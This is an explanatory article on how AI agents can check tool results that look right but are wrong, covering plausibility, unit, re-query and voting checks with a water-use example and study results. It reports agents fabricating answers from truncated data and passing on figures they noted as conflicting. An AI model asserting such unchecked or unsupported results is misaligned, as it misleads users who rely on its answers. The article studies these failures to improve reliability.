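# How AI agents can check tool results that look right but are wrong

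## Tool results that look right and are wrong

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it gives an answer. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It cannot look up yesterday's prices or open a company's records, so developers give it tools such as web search, database queries, a calculator, a place to run code, and sometimes a second language model that writes reports on request. People argued for years about what "agent" should mean. After gathering 211 definitions, Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on similar wording, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

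A model uses tools through a harness, the ordinary program code around the model that runs its tool calls and passes the results back. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a similar definition and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.) Suppose a user asks how much water the households of a town of 50,000 people used in June. The harness sends the model this question with a list of tools, including one that searches the water utility's database, and a description of the inputs each tool accepts. The model then writes a short piece of text in a prescribed format that names the tool and fills in the inputs: the town, the month, and a filter that restricts the search to households. This text is a tool call, which *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes as the step that turns a language model into an agent. The harness runs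 the search and adds whatever comes back to the end of the conversation. The model rereads the conversation, including the result, and either writes another call or answers the user.

If all goes well, the new line contains the figure 225,000 cubic metres. That is about 150 litres per person per day, because 50,000 people using 150 litres a day for 30 days use 225 million litres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres.

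The model sees only the returned text from this process. It can also draw on the rest of the conversation and what it learned in training, but it does not see the table the number came from or the search the database ran.

A timeout is easy to notice because the harness puts an error message where the result should be. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a tool that fails returns a result with the field `isError: true`, which the model reads and can act on, according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*. Understanding such a message takes no knowledge of the subject being looked up. A wrong number in the normal format has no such marker, and an agent can catch it only by having some idea of what the right number would look like. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of errors that tools return without any signal, illustrates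 this with 120 × 131. Someone who has not worked out the product still expects a number above 10,000 that ends in zero, and will distrust a calculator that shows anything else.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much error messages help agents notice faulty tool results. The study used 24 multi-step tasks from a benchmark whose simulated file systems, trading desks and travel bookings run as real programs, and introduced one tool fault per run. In some runs, the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected an input whose name had changed, each time with an explicit error. In others, it returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. A second language model, which did not know whether anything had gone wrong, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the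 result as a problem. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value and no error message. Detection rates for the three faults with error messages were within a percentage point of one another, although a timeout calls for a retry, a missing tool for a new plan and a renamed input for a rewritten call, which suggests that agents respond to the message itself.

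The 58.8% figure overstates how well the agents detect problems, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked. But an agent that noticed a problem and didn't mention it was counted as missing it. None of the six models (variants of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3) is among the strongest of 2026.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents asserted a wrong answer in 16.0% of runs after a plain refusal and in 35.2% after a partial result that looked complete. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true total was 48,750, because it summed only the half of the rows that a truncated read had returned. In the main runs, truncated data also led to a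 wrong answer 38.3% of the time, while after a "permission denied" error, agents admitted 78.1% of the time that they had no result. The 38.3% figure is probably too low, since in 84 of the 307 runs where the truncation fault was triggered, there was nothing to cut.

### Four wrong figures for one town

A silent fault is one that makes a tool return a wrong result in the normal format, with no error signal. At least four silent faults can affect the answer to the question about June water use.

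| What went wrong | Figure returned (cubic metres) | Litres per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| The value is in litres, but its label reads "cubic metres" | 225,000,000 | 150,000 |
| The value belongs to a neighbouring town | 238,000 | 159 |
| The database ignored the "households" filter and counted all users | 405,000 | 270 |
| The utility's published figure has a copying error, which other websites repeat | 255,000 | 170 |

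The right figure is 225,000, so the first error is a factor of a thousand and the second is under 6%. The errors also differ in kind. The figure in litres has the right digits but the wrong label, and 238,000 is correct for the neighbouring town, but the request was for a different one. In one respect the copying error is the worst of the four, because the database works as it should, the request is right, and anyone who looks the number up elsewhere may well find 255,000 again.

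In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) describe an agent that asks a laboratory sample catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. It uses an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. The API's documentation gets the name of one filter slightly wrong, so the API ignores that filter and counts all the samples that meet the other condition. The reply still carries status 200, the web's code for success. Of the 15 public research APIs they probed, 11 had at least one silent fault of some kind. Even the three GPT-5.6 models they tested reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of runs with such faults.

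It is hard to say what is to blame in a case like this. The database could have rejected the filter it did not recognise, the documentation could have been correct, and the agent could have compared the filtered count with the unfiltered one. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats a silent failure as a property of the whole path from the agent through the connecting code to the tool, and warns against always blaming the tool. Where the error arises matters for checking, because a check can only catch errors in the part of the path that it covers.

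Five kinds of check can expose such wrong figures. A plausibility check compares a result with what the agent already knows about its likely size, range, sign or unit, such as how many litres a person uses in a day. Re-querying repeats the query, either unchanged or in a different form. An invariant check tests a relation that every correct result, or set of results, must satisfy, such as that household use plus all other use equals the total. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program or gives a warning if a stated property does not hold, for example that June's figure is smaller than the whole year's. Corroboration checks a result against a second source, and is most useful when the two sources are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause.

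### What a flag is worth

All five can miss wrong results and flag correct ones, so measuring how good a check is takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of wrong results that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct results that it flags. When a check flags a result, the agent needs to know the chance that the result is wrong, which also depends on how often the tool returns wrong results. The agent can calculate that chance from these three rates with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

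Take a tool that returns a wrong result 5% of the time, and a check with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 3%. Out of 10,000 results, 500 are wrong, and the check flags 300 of those. The remaining 9,500 are correct, and the check flags 285 of them by mistake. That makes 585 flagged results, of which 300 are wrong, or about 51%. The check passes the other 9,415, and 200 of these are wrong, or about 2%. With *p* for the share of wrong results, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

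$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.03} \approx 0.51$$

A result flagged by this check is about equally likely to be right or wrong, even though the check flags only 3% of correct results. The check is 20 times as likely to flag a wrong result as a correct one, but correct results are 19 times as common, so it flags about equal numbers of each. The chance that a flagged result is wrong would fall to about 17% if only 1% of all results were wrong, and rise to 83% if 20% were.

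So a flag is a reason to investigate a result before discarding it. If a second check has the same rates, makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons, and also flags the result, the chance that the result is wrong rises to about 95%. Running the first check again on the same number adds no information.

Agents' real rates can be a good deal worse than those in the example. If the reactions that Kraishan recorded count as a check, with 58.8% detection and 26.8% false alarms, then at 5% wrong results an agent's complaint is justified about one time in ten. Dip and colleagues gave a separate language model, acting as judge, the outcome of extra queries that test whether a count is consistent with related counts. The judge flagged 82.4% of runs with a silent fault and 13.9% of runs without one. That is much better, but by the same arithmetic about three quarters of its flags would still be false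 alarms. (The 5% is an assumption in both cases, and both studies count runs or trials, so this is a rough comparison.)

The reassuring 2% is also somewhat suspect, because a detection rate of 60% is an average over different kinds of error. A check on litres per person will almost always catch a mislabelled unit and almost never catch a figure for the neighbouring town. If a figure passes that check, the agent can rule out the first fault but has learned almost nothing about the second.

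### Making a check, noticing the error, changing the answer

An agent that reports 405,000 to the user may have failed in one of three ways. It may have copied the number from the tool result without checking it. It may have divided the number by 50,000 people and 30 days, got 270 litres per person per day, and seen nothing odd in that. Or it may have noted that 270 litres a day is a lot for household use and reported 405,000 anyway. These failures need different remedies. For example, a reminder to check won't help an agent that has already checked but doesn't know how much households normally use.

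On the first step, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned truncated or garbled data. In 91% of the runs where such a fault occurred, agents repeated the call at most once. They interpret this as agents accepting the data when they first saw it. The count is a loose measure of checking, since one repeat is a kind of check and an agent can also check without repeating the call. Still, it suggests that most agents in the study had little doubt about the data.

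Kraishan's 58.8% measures noticing, and Kraishan also tested whether noticing goes with recovery. Within each type of fault it did, though the link weakened once Kraishan also held the model fixed. Pooled over all faults, agents that treated the result as a problem reached the correct end state in 55.6% of runs, compared with 55.7% for agents that did not, but those totals mix easy and hard faults. Recovery here meant leaving the simulated environment in the same state as a run without faults. An agent that reads a wrong number and repeats it to the user can therefore count as recovered, because it changes nothing in the environment.

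After noticing an error, an agent needs to find out where it came from before changing the answer, which Sun and colleagues list as a separate stage. A figure of 270 litres could mean an ignored filter, the wrong town or a leaking pipe, and rewriting the filter helps only in the first case. An agent that cannot find the source can reasonably abstain by answering that the matter could not be determined, but agents seldom do this unprompted. When Dip and colleagues passed the judge's verdict to the agent as advice, the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

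## Checking magnitude, range and units

The plausibility check takes the least work of the five kinds of check because the agent does not have to call a tool again. It needs some arithmetic and a rough idea of the right answer. For example, hardly anyone can tell whether 405,000 cubic metres is a lot of water for a town, but the agent can convert that figure to daily use per person, and many people know roughly how much that should be.

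### From a monthly total to a familiar number

Before it calls the database, the agent writes down what it expects, in this case about 150 litres per person per day. It divides the returned figure by 50,000 people and 30 days, and flags the figure if the result differs from its estimate by more than a limit it chose beforehand.

An agent needs to decide what result it expects before it sees the tool's output, because it can easily find reasons to accept a number it has already seen. When Sun and colleagues gave models the output of a broken calculator, the models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. The researchers suggest that the model could work out its own answer in one call and compare it with the tool's in another, but they did not test this.

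It is best to measure the gap as a ratio. If the agent expects 150 litres, a result of 1,500 is 1,350 litres too high and a result of 15 is only 135 litres too low, yet one slipped decimal point explains either. On a logarithmic scale both are equally far from 150. With *x* for the converted result and *x*₀ for the expected value, the gap is

$$g = \left|\log_{10}\frac{x}{x_0}\right|$$

A gap of 1 is a factor of ten, and a gap of 0.3 is about a factor of two. (Physicists call one unit on this scale a dex.) These are the gaps for the four silent faults in the water example:

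| Fault | Litres per person per day | Ratio to the expected value | Gap *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litres labelled as cubic metres | 150,000 | 1,000 | 3.000 |
| "Households" filter ignored | 270 | 1.800 | 0.255 |
| Copying error in the published figure | 170 | 1.133 | 0.054 |
| Neighbouring town | 159 | 1.058 | 0.024 |

If the agent flags anything more than a factor of two away, it catches only the first. A lower limit would catch more, but correct figures also differ from 150. Suppose that the true use in different towns scatters around 150 litres in a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two thirds of towns then lie between 119 and 189 litres. Under that assumption, the limit has these effects:

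| Limit on *g* | Correct figures flagged | Ignored filter flagged | Copying error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (factor 2.0) | 0.3% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 (factor 1.8) | 1.2% | 52% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 (factor 1.12) | 62% | 98% | 67% |

At the lowest limit, the check flags 67% of copying errors and 62% of correct figures, so a flag is almost no evidence of a copying error. The assumed scatter is also rather narrow, which favours the check. American households use around 300 litres per person per day, so an agent that doesn't know which country the town is in has little reason to question a figure of 270.

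A more precise expectation helps more than a lower limit. If the agent knows how much this town's households used last June, it could flag anything more than 30% away from that. This check would easily catch the ignored filter but would still miss the other two. It would also fail if last June's figure came from the same faulty query, because if the database ignores the filter in both years, both figures come out near 270.

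Some limits need no estimate. A volume of water cannot be negative, and a share cannot exceed 100%. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test of engineering calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles, has a separate error category for answers that break a known physical bound, such as a negative temperature. If the bound is right, this check never flags a correct result, but it catches few wrong ones. The agent can't rule out any of the four water figures this way unless it also knows how much water the utility can pump.

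### How good a model's expectations are

The discussion so far takes the 150-litre figure for granted. A model has probably seen figures for household water use many times in training, but the evidence on how well models know less familiar quantities is discouraging.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Depending on the model, a single estimate was within about a factor of three of the correct answer on 12–34% of the questions, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30–63%. If a tool returned the correct answer to every question, and an agent running on one of these models flagged any result more than about a factor of three from its own estimate, it would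 flag roughly 66–88% of the correct results.

All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. The fitted slope varies between models, but at a typical value of 0.3, a model underestimates a quantity a thousand times the crossover by a factor of about eight. A correct large number therefore tends to look too large to a model, and a small number that a fault has inflated may look about right.

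Asking the model again hardly improves its estimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, because the copies tend to be wrong about the same questions in the same way. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so a second model's estimate is less independent than it looks.

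These models are small by 2026 standards (3 to 72 billion parameters) and ran with thinking turned off, and the true answers range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a frontier model would do on a question about household water.

An agent could estimate a range instead of a single number and flag any result outside it. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. The ranges contained it about 65% of the time, so an agent using them would flag about 35% of correct results instead of 1%. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% and 64% when it asked for 99%.

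Epstein and colleagues corrected this with conformal prediction, a method that widens the ranges according to past mistakes. For each question with a known answer, it records how far the true answer fell outside the model's range (a negative number if it fell inside). When the *n* recorded values are sorted from smallest to largest, the value at position 0.99 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, is the amount by which to widen both ends of every new range. On average, at least 99% of new answers will then fall inside, as long as the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones. The method needs at least 99 past cases for a 99% range, and a wider range also lets more wrong results through. It suits an agent that sends similar queries every day and has a log of confirmed results.

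Developers can also write the range into the harness, so that the check does not depend on the model's memory. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that reads physics papers and extracts limits on how strongly dark matter could interact with ordinary matter. Some papers plot the strength of the interaction and others plot its square. At first both the model and the program around it could convert the values, so sometimes both took the square root and sometimes neither did. This produced errors of about 8 dex, a factor of a hundred million, on curves that the model had read correctly.

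Two changes fixed most of this. First, the model now returns the values as plotted and names the quantity, and only the program converts them. The error on one such paper fell to 0.04 dex. Second, the program checks whether the values have a plausible size for the quantity the model named. The strengths are tiny numbers, and their squares are far smaller. If a curve labelled "squared" has values in the usual range for unsquared strengths, the program treats the label as wrong and doesn't take the square root. In one case this avoided an error of 6 dex from a wrong label, the same kind of fault as the litres labelled as cubic metres.

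Three papers triggered this second check. Two ended up within 0.2 dex of the reference curve, and the third was still 3.4 dex off because of a separate reading error. Yuan and Ramanathan call such corrections a heuristic and not an independent verification. That seems right, since a program that overrules a label because of a number's size will eventually overrule a correct label on an unusual result.

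### Carrying units through a calculation

Dimensional analysis checks the calculation rather than the size of the answer. Every physical quantity has a dimension, such as length, mass, time or a combination of these, and a unit is a scale for measuring it. Two quantities must have the same dimension to be added or compared. Any two can be multiplied or divided, and their dimensions multiply or divide too. A program can store a dimension as a list of exponents, such as length 3 and time −1 for the volume of water flowing per unit of time. When it multiplies two quantities, it adds their exponents, and before it adds two quantities, it checks that their lists are equal.

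For the water example, the calculation with its units is

$$\frac{225{,}000\ \text{m}^3}{50{,}000\ \text{persons} \times 30\ \text{days}} \times 1{,}000\ \frac{\text{litres}}{\text{m}^3} = 150\ \frac{\text{litres}}{\text{person} \cdot \text{day}}$$

If the agent multiplies by the population instead of dividing by it, the result is in litres times persons per day, so the agent can tell the formula is wrong without looking at the number. If it forgets to divide by the 30 days, it gets 4,500 litres per person, which it can't compare with a daily figure. If it tries to add the population to the volume, the unit check rejects the sum.

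Dimensional analysis relies on Buckingham's Π theorem, which rewrites a physical law as a relation between dimensionless quantities. It cannot detect a wrong numerical factor, because a factor such as 2 or 1,000 has no dimension. It also works only if each variable is assigned the right dimension. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes an agent that searches data for physical laws, starting from a description in plain language. The system supports its dimensional checks with a table of 247 physical quantities compiled from the literature.

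Software libraries such as Pint for Python track units automatically by attaching one to each number. They stop with an error if a program adds metres to seconds, and convert if it adds metres to feet. The conversion matters because different units can measure the same quantity. *Text2Model* (2025), a study of chemical reactor simulations written by language models, lists mixing joules and calories in the same equation as a typical error. Both measure energy, so the equation passes a check of dimensions alone, even though one term is off by a factor of about 4.2.

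NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another's read the numbers as newton-seconds, understating the impulse by a factor of 4.45. Allen (2026) starts from this case in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* and notes that the most rigorous formal systems for checking units leave out conversions, while practical programming languages allow conversions without proving much about them. Allen's system treats conversions rigorously, with a verified checker that decides whether a set of unit declarations is consistent and determines every conversion factor. But no such system can help when a number arrives from another program with no unit or the wrong one.

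For this reason, a unit check catches none of the four water faults. The figure of 225,000,000 wrongly labelled "cubic metres" still has a unit of volume, and dividing it by people and days gives 150,000 litres per person per day, with consistent units. The size of the number reveals the wrong label, and querying the database for the same amount in litres may reveal it too. The other three figures really are volumes in cubic metres.

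Unit checks on a model's own derivations will probably not find much either. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a set of condensed matter physics problems, counts errors by type for 17 models. Each model made 0 to 6 unit or dimension errors and 123 to 325 conceptual errors. (OpenAI's o3 made 4 and 147.) In Yuan and Ramanathan's system, however, the damaging unit errors arose where the model passed values to the program, so that is probably the better place for the check.

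### Which wrong numbers agents accept

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested whether models notice when a number has the wrong size, sign or digits. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 short arithmetic problems with a calculator's output. A broken version of the calculator replaced a digit (21 for 25), added or removed digits (205 for 25) or flipped the sign (−25 for 25). Accuracy fell by up to 47% below what the same models achieved without any tool. A one-line warning that the tool can be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. A checklist covering sign, magnitude and digits worked about as well.

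The researchers then asked the models only to accept or reject each output. Rejections followed the number of changed characters more closely than the size of the error. Changing 123 to 119 alters two characters, while changing it to −123 adds only one. A plausibility check should be more likely to reject −123, because it is the larger error. All five models also rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the correct answer was above a million. When warned, the smaller models also rejected many correct outputs.

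Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a Python interpreter for arithmetic. In each case they altered only the part of the tool's output relevant to the answer, and counted how often the agent repeated the altered content in its final answer.

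For the arithmetic, they multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of 1 + *p*/100, with *p* between 1 and 100 in one condition and between 101 and 10,000 in the other. In half the problems they also reversed the sign. The factor for each problem stayed the same however often the agent ran the code. For the searches, another model rewrote the results so that a wrong answer fitted into the surrounding text. The wrong answer was a real value that could be confused with the right one (Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor), the answer to an unrelated question ("11" as the chancellor), or an invented name or absurd number (the year 54543 in place of 1971).

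| Tool | Alteration | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Confusable value | 68.0% |
| Web search | Invented or implausible value | 36.9% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% |
| Second model | False claim in place of a true one | 40.1% |
| Second model | False claim added | 27.3% |
| Code | Error of 1–100% | 35.5% |
| Code | Error of 101–10,000% | 24.5% |

The 35.5% is an average of two very different rates. Agents adopted 56.3% of the smaller errors when the sign stayed the same and 14.7% when it was reversed. Many agents therefore use the sign as a range check, and the 35.5% understates how often agents accept a moderately wrong number with the right sign.

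The larger errors, which change the number by a factor of at least two, are more worrying. An agent that compared the tool's result with its own answer on a logarithmic scale would have flagged every one. The agents could usually have worked out their own answer, since the models solved 85.3% of the problems on average without the tool. Yet they adopted 22.7% of the larger errors on problems they could solve unaided. The models varied widely, with Gemini 3.7 Flash adopting 0.7% of the larger errors and GPT-5.4 nano adopting 54.7%.

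Agents also adopted more of the smaller errors in logarithms (57.1%) than in additions (13.0%). This may be partly because models can estimate a sum more easily than a logarithm, but ability doesn't fully explain it, since GPT-5.4 mini solved 93.1% of all the problems without the tool and still adopted 98.7% of the wrong logarithms. In a further test with six models, adoption was 40.2% when the wrong numbers came from the tool and 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the agent had a tool at all, but the models were clearly able to reject these numbers. Some of them noted the conflict in their reasoning and still passed the wrong number on.

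With web search, the three figures fall in roughly the order a plausibility check would produce. An unrelated answer is often the wrong type, such as a number when the question asks for a chancellor. An invented name is the right type and has no magnitude to check. Yang and colleagues pool invented names with absurd numbers, so the 36.9% does not show how often agents accept a year like 54543.

Agents most often accept wrong values that are easily confused with the right one, such as the figure for a neighbouring town. Some trust in search results is reasonable, because an agent should believe a search engine over its own memory about who holds an office today. But agents also adopted the wrong value in 56.4% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. Stronger models did only somewhat better. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6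 adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the confusable values that reached them.

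## Asking the tool again

A second query can sometimes reveal an error that a plausibility check cannot, such as a tool returning the neighbouring town's 238,000 cubic metres instead of the correct 225,000. Re-querying requires no knowledge of the subject and can reveal errors of any size. But the second query has to differ from the first at the point where the error arose, or the agent will get the same wrong number again.

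### Three ways to ask again

The simplest way to ask again is to repeat the identical call. Only the timing and anything random inside the tool will differ. Repeating the call can expose a one-time fault, such as a database adding up June's readings while another program was still loading them. It can't expose a persistent fault, which produces the same wrong figure on every call. The repeat may also never reach the tool, because some harnesses store results and return the stored copy when the same query comes in again. The harness in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project to train a research agent, does this to save time.

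An agent can also restart the task without seeing its first attempt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the new attempt may use a different search, filter or calculation. This can expose one-time faults and mistakes the agent made by chance, such as typing the wrong month. If the new attempt sends the same query, it won't expose a persistent fault.

The agent can also ask the same question in a different form. It can reword the query, use another identifier (the town's official code instead of its name), calculate the answer another way (adding up individual accounts instead of requesting a total), or ask at another level of detail (days instead of a month). Each change avoids part of the path the first query took, and can expose faults only in that part.

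Suppose that all four faults in the water example are persistent. An identical repeat then exposes none of them. A query in a different form can expose each one, though none of these queries is certain to work:

| Fault | Query in a different form | When it still misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Litres labelled as cubic metres | Ask for the amount in litres | The database multiplies the mislabelled figure by 1,000 |
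| Neighbouring town | Ask by the town's official code | The agent found the code by looking up the same ambiguous name |
| "Households" filter ignored | Fetch the individual accounts and add up the households | The accounts don't record the type of customer |
| Copying error in the published figure | Ask for daily figures and add them up | The database holds only the published monthly figure |

The agent has to guess where the fault might be before it can choose a useful query. Asking by town code returns 225,000, which shows that 238,000 was the neighbouring town's figure, but the tool still ignores the filter.

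### What a matching answer is worth

Take again a tool that returns a wrong result 5% of the time, so *p* = 0.05, and let *s* be the share of those wrong results that come from persistent faults. If correct results and persistent errors always repeat, and one-time errors never do, then after two matching answers to the identical call

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)}$$

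If persistent faults cause all the wrong results, *s* is 1 and the chance that the result is wrong is still 5%. It falls to 4% if they cause four fifths of the wrong results, and to 1% if they cause one fifth. More identical calls don't lower it further, because the first repeat has already ruled out one-time errors. The agent usually doesn't know *s* and can't learn it from a match.

An agent learns more from a mismatch between identical calls than from a match. If the database has not changed between the calls, at least one result must be wrong.

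Web search is different because its results change even when nothing is wrong. *DR Tulu* reports sending 100 queries to Google twice. On average, 7.67 of the top ten results matched when the two searches were close together, and 6.01 matched when they were a week apart. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months and found that links appearing both times made up at most 45% of all the links found. An agent that compared lists of links would therefore often raise false alarms. It does better to compare the facts on the linked pages, which vary less. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written search answers on Reddit, found that answers to identical queries often drew on quite different sources but were worded similarly.

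### Starting afresh against checking the first answer

Tao and Yin (2026) tested whether it helps more to start a task afresh or to check the first answer in *When Tools Silently Lie*. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, asks an agent questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and the tool runs the agent's query correctly and then alters the output, so the agent may read that Store A earned 450,000 dollars when it was Store B. The table stays intact, so an agent that looks again can still find the right answer. The main test has 118 tasks, 58 about numbers and 60 about labels, column meanings and supporting documents. With a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the alterations cut the success rate from 92–99% to 59–67%.

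They then ran four procedures with Claude Haiku 4.5. Three of these have two runs and always use the second run's answer, without comparing it with the first.

| Procedure | What the second run receives | Success with altered output | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | (no second run) | 0.89 | 16.9 s |
| Plain second run | The question only | 1.00 | 35.9 s |
| Verification prompt | The question, the first answer as an untrusted claim, and a request to check it against the data | 0.90 | 33.6 s |
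| Checklist | The same, plus a list of things to check (ranges, units, filters, labels and so on), which the first run also receives | 0.97 | 39.8 s |

The plain second run did best, although its prompt didn't mention checking. This was mostly because the program altered only the first suitable output across both runs, so the second run usually read correct data whatever its prompt said. The perfect score shows that starting over gets past a one-time fault, at about twice the running time, but it isn't evidence that the agent detected anything.

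Most of the verification prompt's shortfall has nothing to do with faults, because it scored only about 0.92 even when the tool output was correct. Tao and Yin note that seeing the first answer can focus a check but can also anchor the agent to that answer. Part of the shortfall comes from the automatic scoring. On a sample of 20 tasks, the scoring program gave the verification prompt 0.80, but two human annotators gave it 1.00, the same score they gave the plain second run. They gave the single run 0.80, which confirms the gain from a second run.

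Nearly all of that gain came from the numerical tasks. The single-run agent scored 0.81 on these tasks and 0.97 on the others. After reading an altered output, it looked at the data again in 3% of the numerical runs and 76% of the others.

Tao and Yin also broke down the results by type of alteration, averaged over three models and three frameworks. A "fresh check" is any new tool call that produces relevant evidence. The last column shows how often the agent neither checked nor mentioned a problem.

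| Alteration | Success | Fresh check | Wrong answer adopted without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, mean or rate multiplied by a factor | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Wrong item ranked first | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Label swapped | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Treatment and control groups exchanged | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Outdated description of the data | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Misleading documents retrieved | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
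| Column meanings exchanged | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The success rates are inflated, especially in the top row, because they include runs in which the agent never received an altered output (about a third of the runs in that row). The tasks also differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the errors by difficulty. Still, agents adopted the multiplied numbers most often, although most of the underlying tables had about six rows and one more call would have been enough to redo the sum. Recalculating doesn't reveal a swapped label, because the amount is unchanged. The agent has to check the row to see which store the number belongs to.

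### When the check returns the same wrong result

In a further experiment, the program could alter any suitable output, with a probability between 25% and 100%, so the agent's own checks could also return wrong results. Tao and Yin ran the three two-run procedures on 131 tasks, for a total of 1,572 runs, and the program altered at least one output in 1,054 of them. In 101 runs, the agent made a fresh check and still adopted the wrong answer.

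These agents mostly did not ignore their own checks. In 78 of the 101 runs, every check returned altered output. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered output, but the scoring program found the correct answer in that output in only one case. When every suitable output was altered, all the adoptions the scorer found came from agents that had checked. How often an agent checks is therefore a poor indicator of how often it is right.

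In a smaller controlled experiment, querying again led to the right answer only when the new result was correct. Tao and Yin wrote 24 questions about three public tables, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Claude Haiku 4.5 first received a query result that was 25% too high or too low, and got all 24 wrong. It then either started afresh or reviewed the full record of its first attempt, and received a new result for the same query. Each condition had two attempts per question. When the new result was correct, 48 of 48 fresh starts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. (The other review paged through raw data until it ran out of requests.) When the new result had the same error, none of the 48 fresh starts or 48 reviews gave the right answer.

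In that second condition, the table's rows and every calculation except the faulty query were intact, so an agent could have checked a mean by asking for the sum and the count. None of the 96 attempts completed such a query, compared with 10 of the 48 reviews that received a correct result and so had two conflicting numbers on record. The agents probably saw no reason to look further when the numbers matched, but identical calls can return the same wrong number.

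A different query would have given the right data in most ToxicBench tasks. To test the tasks themselves, Tao and Yin ran a script that read the raw rows instead of requesting a computed result. Even with persistent alterations, the script recovered the right data in all 108 single-table tasks where the alteration had changed the answer. It succeeded in only 2 of 11 tasks that combine several tables, because there the program also altered the raw rows before they reached the script. The tables are tiny and the errors artificial, so this method could be harder to use on a real database.

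### Several attempts and a vote

An agent could also start fresh several times and take the majority answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised the accuracy of three models from 74–82% to 87–88%, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained about one point.

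Voting gains so little because many errors repeat. An early wrong step commits the agent to a wrong path, and it takes the same step in the next run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate and consistent of the four models, made 61% of its errors on questions where it took nearly the same path in every run, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Agreement also reflects how easy the question is, and once Mehta controlled for difficulty, Claude's consistency no longer predicted whether it was right. The tools in this study worked correctly. A persistent tool fault would add errors that all runs share.

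Attempts that run in parallel can be compared before they finish. *ExComm* (2026) analysed the errors of four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite working in parallel, and found that 67.0% to 71.5% of errors contradicted something another copy believed at the same step. For 5.6% to 13.6% of errors, another copy held the same wrong belief. The rest concerned points on which no other copy had a belief. A contradiction doesn't show which copy is right, so a separate process in the system uses tools to settle it. That process adds its finding as a suggestion to the notes of only the copies in conflict. It doesn't delete their old beliefs, because the finding can be wrong too.

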